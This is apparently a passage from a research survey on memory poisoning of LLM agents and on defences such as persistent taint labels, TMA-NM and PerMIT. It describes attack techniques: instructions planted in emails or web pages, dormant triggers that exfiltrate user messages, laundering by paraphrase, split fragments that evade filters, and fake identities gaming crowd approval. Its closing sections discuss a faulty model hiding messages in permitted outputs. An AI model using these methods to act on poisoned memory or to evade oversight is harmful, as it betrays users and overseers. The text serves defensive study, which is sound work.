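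Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs. One of them, HERMES, starts each session by copying its memory into the system prompt, which contains the developer's opening instructions. This is the same problem as the pasted-note accident in the first section, except that here the copying is part of the product's design.

### Written, retrieved, acted on

A poisoning attack has to get its text into memory, have it retrieved in a later session, and change what the agent does. Papers report a rate for each step but name the rates differently. In MemoryDojo, "attack success rate" is the rate of harmful actions in the session where the poison arrives, while Dash and colleagues use the term for the rate at which poison reaches memory. Their "retrieval success rate" measures changed behaviour, whereas MemoryDojo's measures whether the poison appears in the retrieved context. The abstract of *Hidden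 in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives 60–89% as the rate at which retrieved memories lead to the attacker's action, and the results table supports this, but the introduction mislabels the same range as a retrieval rate.

MemSecBench has figures for all three steps. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5), or 7,440 runs in all. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of runs, and the agent later retrieved it in 76.1%. In 50.3% the agent also adopted it and caused the harm that the case tests for, such as sending details of a home's locks and cameras to a repair company without asking. Each figure is a share of all runs, so dividing it by the one before gives the chance of that step once the previous one has succeeded:

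- written: 84.2%
- retrieved, if written: 76.1 / 84.2 = 90.4%
- harmful action, if retrieved: 50.3 / 76.1 = 66.1%

0.842 × 0.904 × 0.661 = 0.503

Quoting the first figure as the success rate would overstate the harm by two-thirds. The 50.3% figure also doesn't predict the rate for ordinary users, because each later task was written to give the agent a reason to recall the poisoned memory, and in some cases the malicious content arrived as a direct instruction in the chat.

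Multiplying MemoryDojo's write and retrieval rates in the same way would count failed writes twice, because its retrieval rate already covers all runs, including those where the poison never reached memory.

### What the attacks achieved

Pulipaka and colleagues planted text in documents that a user asks an assistant to read. The text is meant to make the assistant remember something false about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. They tested whether the assistant saved the false memory on 700 pairs of documents and memories, and tested later behaviour on 400 of those memories. The table covers memories meant to change what an agent does, when the model manages its own memory and the later request is on a related topic.

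| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored false memories, but when one was in place, the model acted on it more often than not. The full attack, from storing a false memory to acting on it, had success rates from 3% to 66%. When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the attack succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

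The same researchers tried attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their simulations, so these counts show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is. They also cover only the first step, getting the false memory stored.

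How freely an agent uses its memory strongly affects whether poison carries over between sessions. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 cases on HERMES and OpenClaw, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Poison reached memory in 66.7% of cases on HERMES and 34.3% on OpenClaw. Once there, it changed behaviour in a later session 64.7% of the time on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw, which reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. The gap could differ with other models.

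Yang and colleagues tested memory poisoning over longer periods by joining AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. They planted one malicious text in a tool result, usually in the first session. A second model had improved the text in a separate practice environment. The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, such as banking.

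| Memory system | Harmful action in first session | Written | Retrieved, later tasks | Acted on, if retrieved | Harmful action, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% |

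In all five systems, the attack did more damage per task after the first session than during it. A benchmark that stops when the session ends, as AgentDojo normally does, would have missed this later damage. With the unimproved text, the attack did more damage during the first session than after it. Graphiti stored the poison every time but retrieved it least often, partly because its search returns facts from the graph rather than the saved sessions.

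Poisoned memories do less harm when the agent's memory also holds many ordinary conversations. When the agent began with about 48 ordinary conversations in memory and then did several kinds of work, the share of later tasks with harmful actions fell below 6% in every system, and to zero in Letta. But 45% of the Memora runs still included at least one harmful action, which matters because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

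Poisoned entries also multiply. In the runs behind the table, between 37% and 63% of the retrievals that contained poison included entries that the memory system had written or rewritten in later sessions. Deleting the first poisoned entry would leave these later entries in place.

### Why filters and single-session defences fall short

A natural defence is to inspect text before the agent stores it. Dash and colleagues tried four detectors built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks with 1% false alarms. It caught 84.4% of attacks containing commands or conditional instructions, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures. For example, a false statement about which website handles a company's passwords contains no instruction for a detector to find. Retraining three of the detectors on memory attacks somewhat improved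 two of them but didn't improve PromptArmor.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested various instructions telling the model not to form memories from outside documents. The best wording cut the write rate for false preferences and beliefs to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to that wording. On Claude and Gemini, the rate stayed at zero with the same defence, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the model.

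Filters also examine entries one at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what this misses, using 1,227 cases, ten models and three kinds of memory, with five runs of each. Some attacks use a single false record. Some split the false claim into several records that each look harmless, and others use a record that has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly accounts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent's later answer matched the attacker's goal.

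| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Model judges each write | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The consistency check stops nearly all the simple attacks, but more than a fifth of the others still succeed. Giving less weight to unreliable sources is the most effective single defence against split attacks, probably because the claim fails if one fragment is lost, but it has little effect on other kinds of attack.

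To show that the fragments work jointly, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved context and measured how far the answer moved. Write Δᵢ for the change when record i is missing, Δⱼ for record j, and Δᵢⱼ for the change when both are missing. Their measure of interaction is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

If a failed attack counts as a change of 1, an attack that needs both records has Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, because removing either record or both stops it. If either record is enough by itself, only removing both stops the attack, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The pair of web pages that defeats NeuroTaint's one-source-at-a-time test is an example of this second case. The split attacks in MemPoison had an average Ω of 0.18.

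An advantage of labels here is that no one has to recognise a fragment as harmful when it arrives. If all the fragments came from outsiders' emails, each is untrusted, and so is anything the agent derives from them. Labels would also help with cleanup, because an entry's recorded sources would at least narrow down what to delete. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair a poisoned memory, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but removed it without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1%.

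None of these groups ran FIDES or CaMeL, so the case against using those designs alone across sessions rests mainly on how they work. *MemLineage* treats FIDES as compatible with a memory that labels its entries, and suggests running one on top of the other. CaMeL's fixed program controls which steps untrusted data can cause, but *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that this does nothing about false data that the agent believes.

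### An experiment with labels that last

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested an IFC design across sessions in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. Their attacker sends one email to a user whose assistant can read and send mail. Text from the email enters the assistant's memory and has no visible effect until the user mentions money, health or another sensitive subject. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack worked in 80–100% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory system. Each rate is based on 60 runs.

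The IFC defence uses two labels, tainted and untainted. Whatever the assistant reads from the inbox is tainted, and so is everything it saves to memory afterwards in that session. Memory entries keep their labels, so a later session that retrieves a tainted entry becomes tainted too, and code then blocks every tool that sends mail. The table compares this defence with the others, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and a memory that stores conversations in searchable chunks. Das and colleagues measured usefulness as an equally weighted average over seven kinds of harmless task.

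| Defence | Attacks succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing after reading mail | 5% | 71% |
| Persistent labels | 0% | 71% |

With persistent labels, no attack succeeded on any of the four memory systems with either model. For Gemini, the attacker had adapted the email to each defence, but the result follows from the rule itself, because a payload must be retrieved to have any effect and retrieving it disables sending. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the defence's drawbacks than about its security. Das and colleagues prove a noninterference result for the two-session attack, assuming that every tainted text keeps its label. Their proof excludes covert channels and agents that rewrite tainted content into an entry marked untainted,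 so it does not cover the label losses described above.

Persistent labels make the assistant much less useful. On average, it was no more useful than an assistant that saved nothing after reading mail, although the two fail at different tasks. The assistant with persistent labels can remember what it read but can't send mail in a session that has used the inbox or a tainted memory, so it completes none of the tasks that require reading a message and answering it. An outsider could also exploit this restriction by sending an email that produces a memory matching many of the user's requests. The assistant would then keep retrieving that memory and losing the ability to send mail.

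Some of the drawbacks come from labelling a whole session at once. *AgentKernel* (2026) presents an operating system for agents that instead labels each memory by the parts of the session that support it, so one email doesn't taint everything the agent learned that day. The labels are only as good as the matching of memories to sources, and an attacker can write text that makes the matching harder. The designers accept this risk and restrict the agent's tools separately in case a label is too permissive. The Trojan Hippo attack has also been tested on two memory stores with persistent labels, *PerMIT* and the design in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which the next section examines.

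Under the scheme of Das and colleagues, Monday's note is tainted because the assistant read the outsider's email before writing it, so nothing in the note can cause the assistant to send mail on Tuesday. This protects the salary only by coincidence, because taint records where text came from, not who may read it. If Monday's session had opened the salary file and no email, the note would be untainted, and on Tuesday the assistant could mail the figure to anyone.

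## PerMIT and origin-bound authority, memory that keeps its labels

Das and colleagues tested persistent labels that stop an assistant from sending any mail once it has retrieved one tainted memory. Two designs from 2026 try to keep that protection with fewer restrictions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* presents TMA-NM, which lets the agent read every stored entry but limits which entries can lead to a payment, a message or a changed setting. PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues built at AWS AI Labs, hides untrusted entries from the planner and releases their text only after someone approves it.

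### How an entry can lose its origin

Suppose an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note, which now looks like its own work, and sends the list. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* calls this laundering. An attacker can also launder text by getting a trusted tool to repeat it, or by planting several entries that make the same false claim, so that the claim seems to have independent support.

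The paper uses laundering to define "non-malleable". Let D(x) be the trust level that a defence gives to entry x, on the scale untrusted < agent < trusted, and let τ be any sequence of the three laundering steps. The defence is non-malleable if

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x), for every entry x and every sequence τ.

It is malleable if even one entry can gain trust in this way. The definition rules out only increases that an attacker can cause alone, so the user or another trusted party may still raise an entry's trust.

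A filter that scores text for signs of an attack is malleable, because rewording the text changes the score. A record of which memory entries came from which others is also malleable if the link can disappear when the agent writes a summary. A label based only on where the information first came from avoids both problems, as long as every summary inherits the label.

### TMA-NM, which limits what an entry can cause

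In TMA-NM, a monitor labels each entry when the agent stores it. The monitor is ordinary code outside the model. It bases the label on the channel through which the text arrived and ignores any claims in the text about itself.

| Origin | What the entry may do |
|---|---|
| The user | lead to a consequential action |
| A trusted tool | lead to a consequential action |
| The agent's own note | inform an answer |
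| Any other outside source | nothing, unless someone raises its trust |

A note takes the lowest trust level among its sources, and a tool's result takes the lowest level among the arguments and stored entries that went into the call. A trusted tool that repeats an attacker's text therefore returns an untrusted result. This rule is the join from the first section, applied to integrity.

TMA-NM allows unrestricted retrieval. Before a consequential action, the monitor checks whether the value that matters most for security, such as the payee, came from an untrusted entry. If so, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user. A company registry and a bank's confirmation would count as independent, but two services with the same owner or the same underlying data would not. The user's approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and can be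 used only once.

The inheritance rule works only if the monitor can identify what went into a note. The paper concedes that this is hard when the agent internally combines several untrusted fragments into a value. One of its studies traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising them. As written, the published check looks only for untrusted entries, so it would allow a payment based on one of the agent's own notes, although according to the table such notes may only inform.

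### PerMIT, which limits what the planner can read

With a single user, PerMIT labels each entry as typed by the user, confirmed by the user, written by the planner, or untrusted. All tool output, including error messages, starts as untrusted, as does anything the user pastes. The planner receives only a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the text it refers to. FIDES hides data in variables in much the same way, but PerMIT's handles refer to storage that outlasts the session.

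A quarantined model searches the untrusted entries and can summarise them, but its summaries are untrusted too. The planner gets the same kind of handle whether or not a search finds anything, so a failed search gives it no information.

PerMIT never edits an entry or changes its label. When the user approves a piece of untrusted text, PerMIT makes a new copy labelled "confirmed" and leaves the original unchanged. A memory system that merges entries in place, as Mem0 does, could attach an old approval to new text. PerMIT avoids this because each approval applies to an exact string of bytes.

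The check before a tool call depends on the kind of tool. An argument to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends mail or money, skips approval only if it exactly matches something the user typed or has confirmed for that tool. Tools that only fetch data accept any text the planner can read. A handle passed to any tool triggers a request for approval. The request shows the exact text and where it came from, and marks any source named in the text itself as unverified. A person or a language model can approve or deny the request.

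Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a dentist. One web result contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files to an attacker. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a sister and types her email address. The planner finds a handle for the number and uses it as the body of the email. If the handle leads to the planted instruction, the approval request shows that instruction and the user can reject it. If it leads to the right number, the user approves and the email goes out. The planner never reads the planted instruction in either case. But if the web page had listed a wrong number, the user would have had little reason to reject it.

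### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem about TMA-NM is that a memory entry of untrusted origin can authorise a consequential action only if at least k independent trusted sources supported it or the user gave a new approval for that action. This holds in every reachable state of the model. A model checker tested all 3,270 reachable states of a small version with three entries, at most two sessions and k = 2.

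In the same small model, a defence that judges content, or relies on links that an attacker can break by changing content, fails when the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. The main property also fails if the monitor doesn't record the origins of entries when they are written. The model checker confirmed that no single step can break this property, but extending the result to any number of entries and sessions relies on an argument by hand.

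This is a trace property in Clarkson and Schneider's sense, and is much weaker than noninterference. If an outsider's note persuades the assistant not to pay a bill, the outsider has changed what the assistant did, but there is no action to check.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. The first, Action Integrity, is that in every run from a valid starting state, each argument aᵢ of every call t(a₁, …, aₙ) to a sensitive tool t either exactly matches text the user typed or is text the user approved for t, at that call or earlier. This is also a trace property, and it doesn't cover the decision to make the call.

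The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs and comes much closer to noninterference. Both runs start with the same readable memory and history, receive the same typed input and make the same random choices, but their untrusted data may differ in any way. Let DT(ρ) be the complete record of what run ρ displayed for approval and what was decided, and let Beh(ρ) be the planner's operations, tool calls and replies. Then

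DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Untrusted data can therefore influence the planner only through what PerMIT displays and what the user decides. This is noninterference with a deliberate exception for endorsement. If Tuesday's session never displays anything from memory, the email's author has no influence on it. The theorem doesn't cover the two runs if they display different text.

The proof assistant Lean checked both theorems for runs of any length in the single-user core. Some extensions, including the memory sharing described below, have only ordinary written proofs.

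All these results depend on assumptions about the software and people around the store.

| Assumption | In TMA-NM | In PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are correct at the source | The monitor identifies every channel correctly | The system can tell typing from pasting and tool output |
| Nobody tampers with the store | An attacker can't forge an origin | Stored text and labels never change |
| Every access goes through the check | The monitor sees all writes, actions and inputs to tools | The interpreter controls all access to memory and tools |
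| Approvals are sound | The supporting sources are independent and the user's channel is secure | The display is accurate and, for Action Integrity, the user intends each approval |

PerMIT trusts no tool, so it relies less on its data sources being uncompromised. TMA-NM trusts some tools, and if an attacker takes one over, everything it returns gets a trusted label. TMA-NM also keeps a log in which each record contains a cryptographic hash of the previous one. This makes later edits to its recorded decisions detectable but doesn't prevent them. Wang and colleagues found that few agent systems report any protection of their records against tampering.

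The third assumption can easily fail. Jiang and colleagues found an error in the code for Das and colleagues' defence: a tool for searching email marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that controlled outgoing mail. With GLM-5 as the agent, two of 20 attacks succeeded on each of two memory systems, although the rule should have stopped them all. The logs show that mail went out after an untrusted read, but they don't show whether stored memories triggered the attacks.

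### How the two stores performed

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tests TMA-NM with eight models and 192 runs for each type of attack. The first two columns of results give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of legitimate actions allowed when trusted sources supported them.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Supported actions |
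|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Score the content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Follow derivation links | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| IFC within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The zeros are largely because the test gives the monitor the correct origin of every entry. The comparison with single-session IFC is also limited, because that baseline treats everything it retrieves from memory as clean. Jiang and colleagues point out that its failures don't show that every deployment of FIDES or CaMeL would fail. The last column leaves out legitimate actions that rely on untrusted data and have no trusted support. TMA-NM always asks the user about those, and nobody has measured how common they would be in practice.

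A test with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, provides better evidence. The monitor kept the origins in a separate record, so they survived the rewriting. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, while both agents carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The check takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a model that scores the content. At the strictest setting that still allowed every legitimate action, that model missed 25.9% of laundered attacks. It stopped them all only when it blocked everything.

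Attacks that only change what the agent tells the user remained highly effective against TMA-NM, because it is designed to control the agent's actions and not its answers.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo attack. Each cell in the next table gives the average score on seven kinds of harmless task, then the attack success rate, both in per cent. The first two rows use a memory that stores searchable chunks of conversation.

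| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 0 | 73 / 10 | 68 / 80 | 99 / 20 |
| Persistent labels of Das and colleagues | 47 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 67 / 0 |
| PerMIT, always the right decision | 97 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 89 / 0 |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 93 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model decides | 87 / 0 | 83 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
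| PerMIT, approves everything | 97 / 0 | 93 / 10 | 91 / 10 | 89 / 0 |

PerMIT was far more useful than the persistent labels. It was also more useful than the undefended agent with three of the four models, but probably because it searches memory better. Jiang and colleagues didn't run their search method without the approval step, so it's hard to tell how much that step reduces usefulness.

The bottom row matters most for security. Even when PerMIT approved every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, partly because the quarantined model often returned clean text or refused to cooperate. The deciding models therefore faced few dangerous requests, so their perfect record is weak evidence of how they would handle a persuasive one. Jiang and colleagues leave attacks tailored to the decision-maker as an open question.

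Wrong refusals were more common. The agent's own model rejected 9–14% of harmless requests, and a slightly larger Qwen model rejected up to 32%. Harmless tasks produced roughly one request each, which a model could handle but a person would find tiring. The tests didn't measure human effort.

### Endorsement by a crowd

PerMIT can also share memories between users through endorsement by vote. Once N different identities have approved the same text for the same tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed" and later users can use it with that tool without approving it themselves. If someone rejects the entry, its promotion stops, and a panel of up to k later users can restore it with m votes.

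Suppose an attacker controls f identities, of which s can sit on the panel, and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry with probability at least q. Jiang and colleagues prove that the chance of promoting it in one attempt is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(X ≥ m − s), where X is binomial with k − s trials and success probability 1 − q.

The power on the left covers entries promoted without a dispute, where the attacker supplies f approvals and the other N − f come from honest reviewers who all miss the poison. The binomial probability covers entries that a panel wrongly restores. In the paper's main example, N = 10, k = 31, m = 20, f = 2, s = 1 and q = 0.6. These values give a bound of about 0.07% + 0.83% = 0.9%, and promotion rates in its simulations stayed below that.

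An attacker with more identities does much better. With the same N and q, the limit on undisputed promotion rises as follows:

| Attacker's identities | Limit on undisputed promotion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 8 | 16% |
| 10 | 100% |

Ten identities can promote an entry without help from honest ones, so the guarantee depends on whoever checks that each account belongs to a different person or organisation. PerMIT counts only an identity's first decision on a given text, so voting twice doesn't help. But a reworded entry counts as new, and its votes start from zero. If an attacker made 100 attempts, each with an independent 0.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. PerMIT limits how many entries an identity can submit in a given period, which slows this attack but doesn't stop it.

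Honest reviewers who all use the same language model can also fail together, because a text that fools one may fool most of them. In the simulations, correlated mistakes raised the risk. In a live test with communities of up to 90 agents, each community built on a single model family, none of 12 planted attacks was promoted. Twelve attacks are too few to rule out a success rate of 10% or even 20%.

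An attacker can also use spare identities to reject good entries. PerMIT limits how many open rejections each identity can have, and a user can still approve a disputed entry for their own use.

In TMA-NM, only trusted sources can support a value, so agreement among even a thousand untrusted accounts adds no support. In a test that required two sources, attacks never succeeded when one source was compromised, but 67% succeeded when two independent sources were. Ignoring untrusted accounts makes the system safer against fake ones, but it also prevents ordinary users from helping to establish that an entry is sound.

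### Monday's entries on Tuesday

Suppose Monday's session stores the outsider's email, the salary, a note based on both, an address the user typed, and a reminder the planner wrote itself. The next table shows how each design would treat these items on Tuesday, assuming TMA-NM trusts the tool that read the salary file.

| Entry | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email | readable, can't lead to an action without support | hidden until approved |
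| Salary | readable and trusted | hidden until approved |
| Note based on both | readable, can't lead to an action without support | hidden until approved |
| Address typed by the user | readable and trusted | readable, any tool may receive it |
| Planner's own reminder | readable, may inform an answer | readable, needs approval for sensitive tools |

If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice in the note, and the account number came from the outsider, neither design pays without further evidence or approval. TMA-NM looks for two trusted sources that confirm the number and otherwise prompts the user. PerMIT shows the number to whoever makes its decisions. If that person or model approves a false number, the number stays approved for the payment tool, and the planner can reuse it in a later payment without a new request. PerMIT still requests approval for any amount that the user has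 neither typed nor confirmed for that tool. TMA-NM would prompt the user about the account again.

The designs differ more when the outsider's text contains no value for the assistant to use. For example, the email might claim that a supplier has gone bankrupt. TMA-NM lets Tuesday's planner read the claim, and the planner may leave the supplier unpaid as a result. PerMIT keeps the claim from the planner until someone approves it. But if the user says "finish what we started yesterday", the planner needs to read the note, and approving the whole note also releases the outsider's claim. The claim can then influence which tools the planner calls, although the arguments of sensitive calls must still pass the check.

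### Does the salary stay secret?

Both designs label entries by origin, which doesn't determine who may read them. In TMA-NM, for example, if the tool that reads the salary file is trusted, the salary gets one of the most permissive labels in the store. An attacker can't easily have the salary sent to an address planted in an email, because that address is untrusted. But if the user asks the assistant to send a contractor an update and types the contractor's address, TMA-NM doesn't stop the assistant from mentioning the salary.

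PerMIT does better, mostly because it treats all tool output as untrusted. The planner can't read the salary on Monday, so it can't mention the salary in a message or write a reminder only when the salary is high. Jiang and colleagues also prove that unapproved text can't reach any tool, even inside a search query or web address, until someone approves that exact text for that tool.

This protection weakens with the first approval. Suppose the user lets the assistant email the salary to the personnel department on Monday. The approval applies to the figure and the email tool, not to a particular recipient, so on Tuesday the assistant could send the same figure to any address the user has typed. Approval also makes the figure readable to the planner, which could then put it in a web search. An optional stricter mode requires approval for each data tool, so the search would need approval but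 Tuesday's email would not. If the user had typed the salary themselves, even Monday's email would have needed no approval.

A planner that has read the salary can also leak it without copying it. Suppose the user has typed two possible replies to the contractor, "Thursday works" and "Friday works", as separate entries. Both pass PerMIT's check, so the planner can send one if the salary is above 100,000 and the other if it isn't. Action Integrity holds either way, because the user typed every word that was sent. To stop the leak, PerMIT would need a confidentiality label that carries over from the salary to the planner's later choices, and a check of that label against the email's recipients.

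## What a session can still pass on through permitted outputs

Labels record which data went into a text, but not the choices the model made in writing it. A later session that reads the text also sees the results of those choices. The third question in the first section was whether Monday's session can pass on a message of its own.

Suppose that on Monday the assistant opens neither the outsider's email nor the salary file, and writes a reminder to order paper at the user's request. The reminder is trusted and public, as in the first section, so Tuesday's planner may read it and act on it. But the model could have worded the reminder in many ways or added a suggestion about which supplier to use. If any of these choices changes what Tuesday's session does, Monday's model has influenced that session through a permitted output.

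Let N be the set of notes that Monday's model could have written from the same inputs, and T(n, q), as before, the tool calls that Tuesday's session makes after reading note n and request q. Monday's model passes nothing on if

T(n, q) = T(n′, q), for every request q and any two notes n and n′ in N.

The formulas in the first section vary the email or the salary, while this one keeps both fixed and varies the note.

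Wiping the sandbox between sessions limits the damage a faulty model can do. If the model adopts a harmful aim during one session, the wipe should remove it, but a message hidden in permitted outputs could carry the aim into a later session. Published tests suggest that some language models can hide short messages in ordinary-looking text, though not reliably.

### What three designs assume about the model

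FIDES, APPA and LLMbda, the programming language for agents in *The LLMbda Calculus*, are all built to control the effects of secrets and outsiders' data, but they differ in how far they trust the model.

| Design | Assumption about the model | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | trusted, and a fixed function in the proof | implicit flows, timing, the length of network packets |
| LLMbda | any probability distribution over replies, given the conversation | whether a program finishes, and tools and data outside the language |
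| APPA | may propose any tool call | timing, and covert channels from a malicious model |

Costa and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers with data that tools fetch and observes the effects of some tool calls. They acknowledge that a model can misread the user or make an unnecessary call even when all its data are trusted. FIDES gives such a mistake the same label as a correct call.

Garby and colleagues prove a noninterference theorem that assumes much less. It holds even for a badly trained or fully compromised model, because any code the model generates runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. A plan that endorses nothing has only the authority that the developer's tools allow.

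The theorem still permits Monday's message. The theorem compares runs whose hidden inputs differ, such as two runs with different salaries. If a model adds "preferably from the supplier on the corner" to its reminders whatever the salary is, it satisfies the theorem. The added words also get the most permissive label, because LLMbda treats anything unlabelled as trusted and public.

The theorem also assumes that a reply depends only on the conversation and chance. If the company hosting the model kept its own record of earlier sessions and fed it into new ones, Monday's session could influence Tuesday's without any text passing through the language. Garby and colleagues list a related limitation. Their calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, but a note on a real disk is outside the program.

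Kravchenko and colleagues place the model outside the trusted part of APPA. It can propose anything, but it can't forge an approval or widen what an approver may allow. However, only tool results lower the conversation's label. Text the model writes doesn't, so if the conversation is clean, the label checks let the assistant save any wording it chooses. The labelled memory stores in the previous section give an agent's own notes less authority than the user's words, but Tuesday's planner still reads the notes.

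### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a similar problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The customer can already control which files the service opens, but the service can still do its job badly or send the customer's data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong results that the customer can notice, while a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is to prevent any program from leaking data, however its owner wrote it. Lampson doesn't require a program that works unconfined to keep working when confined.

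He lists the ways he could think of for data to escape. Most have an obvious counterpart in an agent.

| Lampson's service | An agent's session |
|---|---|
| remembers data until its owner calls it | saves a memory entry |
| writes a permanent file | leaves a note or a report |
| creates a temporary file, whose existence the owner checks | leaves a reminder or doesn't |
| sends a message to another program | sends an email or opens a ticket |
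| affects the bill that its owner receives | affects the bill for the model's use |
| affects which files are locked | affects which documents others can edit |
| affects how fast the machine runs | affects how long other sessions wait |

Lampson sorts these into three groups. *Storage channels* are places the service can write to and another program can read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. *Covert channels* are things nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, add the term *timing channel* for passing information through the timing of events. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so a developer can't expect to remove it by fixing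 bugs.

Lampson then proposes rules for confining the service. It must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Wiping an agent's sandbox serves this purpose. Every program the service calls must be either trusted or confined as well, since Lampson considers it impractical to forbid such calls altogether. For an agent, this rule applies to every tool. A search service that shows recent queries to later users would let one session pass information to another.

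Lampson suggests *masking* legitimate and covert channels. The customer decides in advance what the service may feed into each channel, and the operating system enforces that decision. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from a published price list and send it with the order, as companies do with purchase orders. To mask the running time, the operating system can slow the service down so that it takes as long as the customer specified.

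Masking works for Monday's bill and running time, but not for the note. To mask the note, the user would have to specify exactly what it should say, which would leave the assistant nothing to decide. Lampson could leave the service's results unrestricted because they went back to the customer, who already owned the data. But the next session reads the assistant's note, so information can pass between sessions through the permitted output itself.

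For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also offers the less demanding option of limiting how much a channel can carry. He estimates that a suitably restricted bill could reveal only a few bits or tens of bits. But a channel has to be found before it can be limited, and he warns that there is unlikely to be a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Counting what a report can carry

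The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. An output with k forms that a reader can tell apart has a capacity of log₂ k bits. We can calculate this without knowing how a sender would use the channel.

Suppose the assistant writes 50 reports a day and saves them where later sessions can read them. Each report could take any of 16 forms, all equally acceptable to the user. Each report can then carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a day's reports can carry up to 50 × 4 = 200 bits. If each report could only be a yes or a no, the daily limit would be 50 bits.

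Besides choosing a form, the assistant can pass on information by sending nothing or by choosing the minute of an eight-hour day in which it sends each report. The next table counts these possibilities too.

| Output | Possible outcomes | Bits per output | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Yes, no or nothing | 3 | 1.6 | 79 |
| Report in one of 16 forms | 16 | 4 | 200 |
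| Report in one of 16 forms, or nothing | 17 | 4.1 | 204 |
| Report in one of 16 forms, at any of 480 minutes | 7,680 | 12.9 | 645 |

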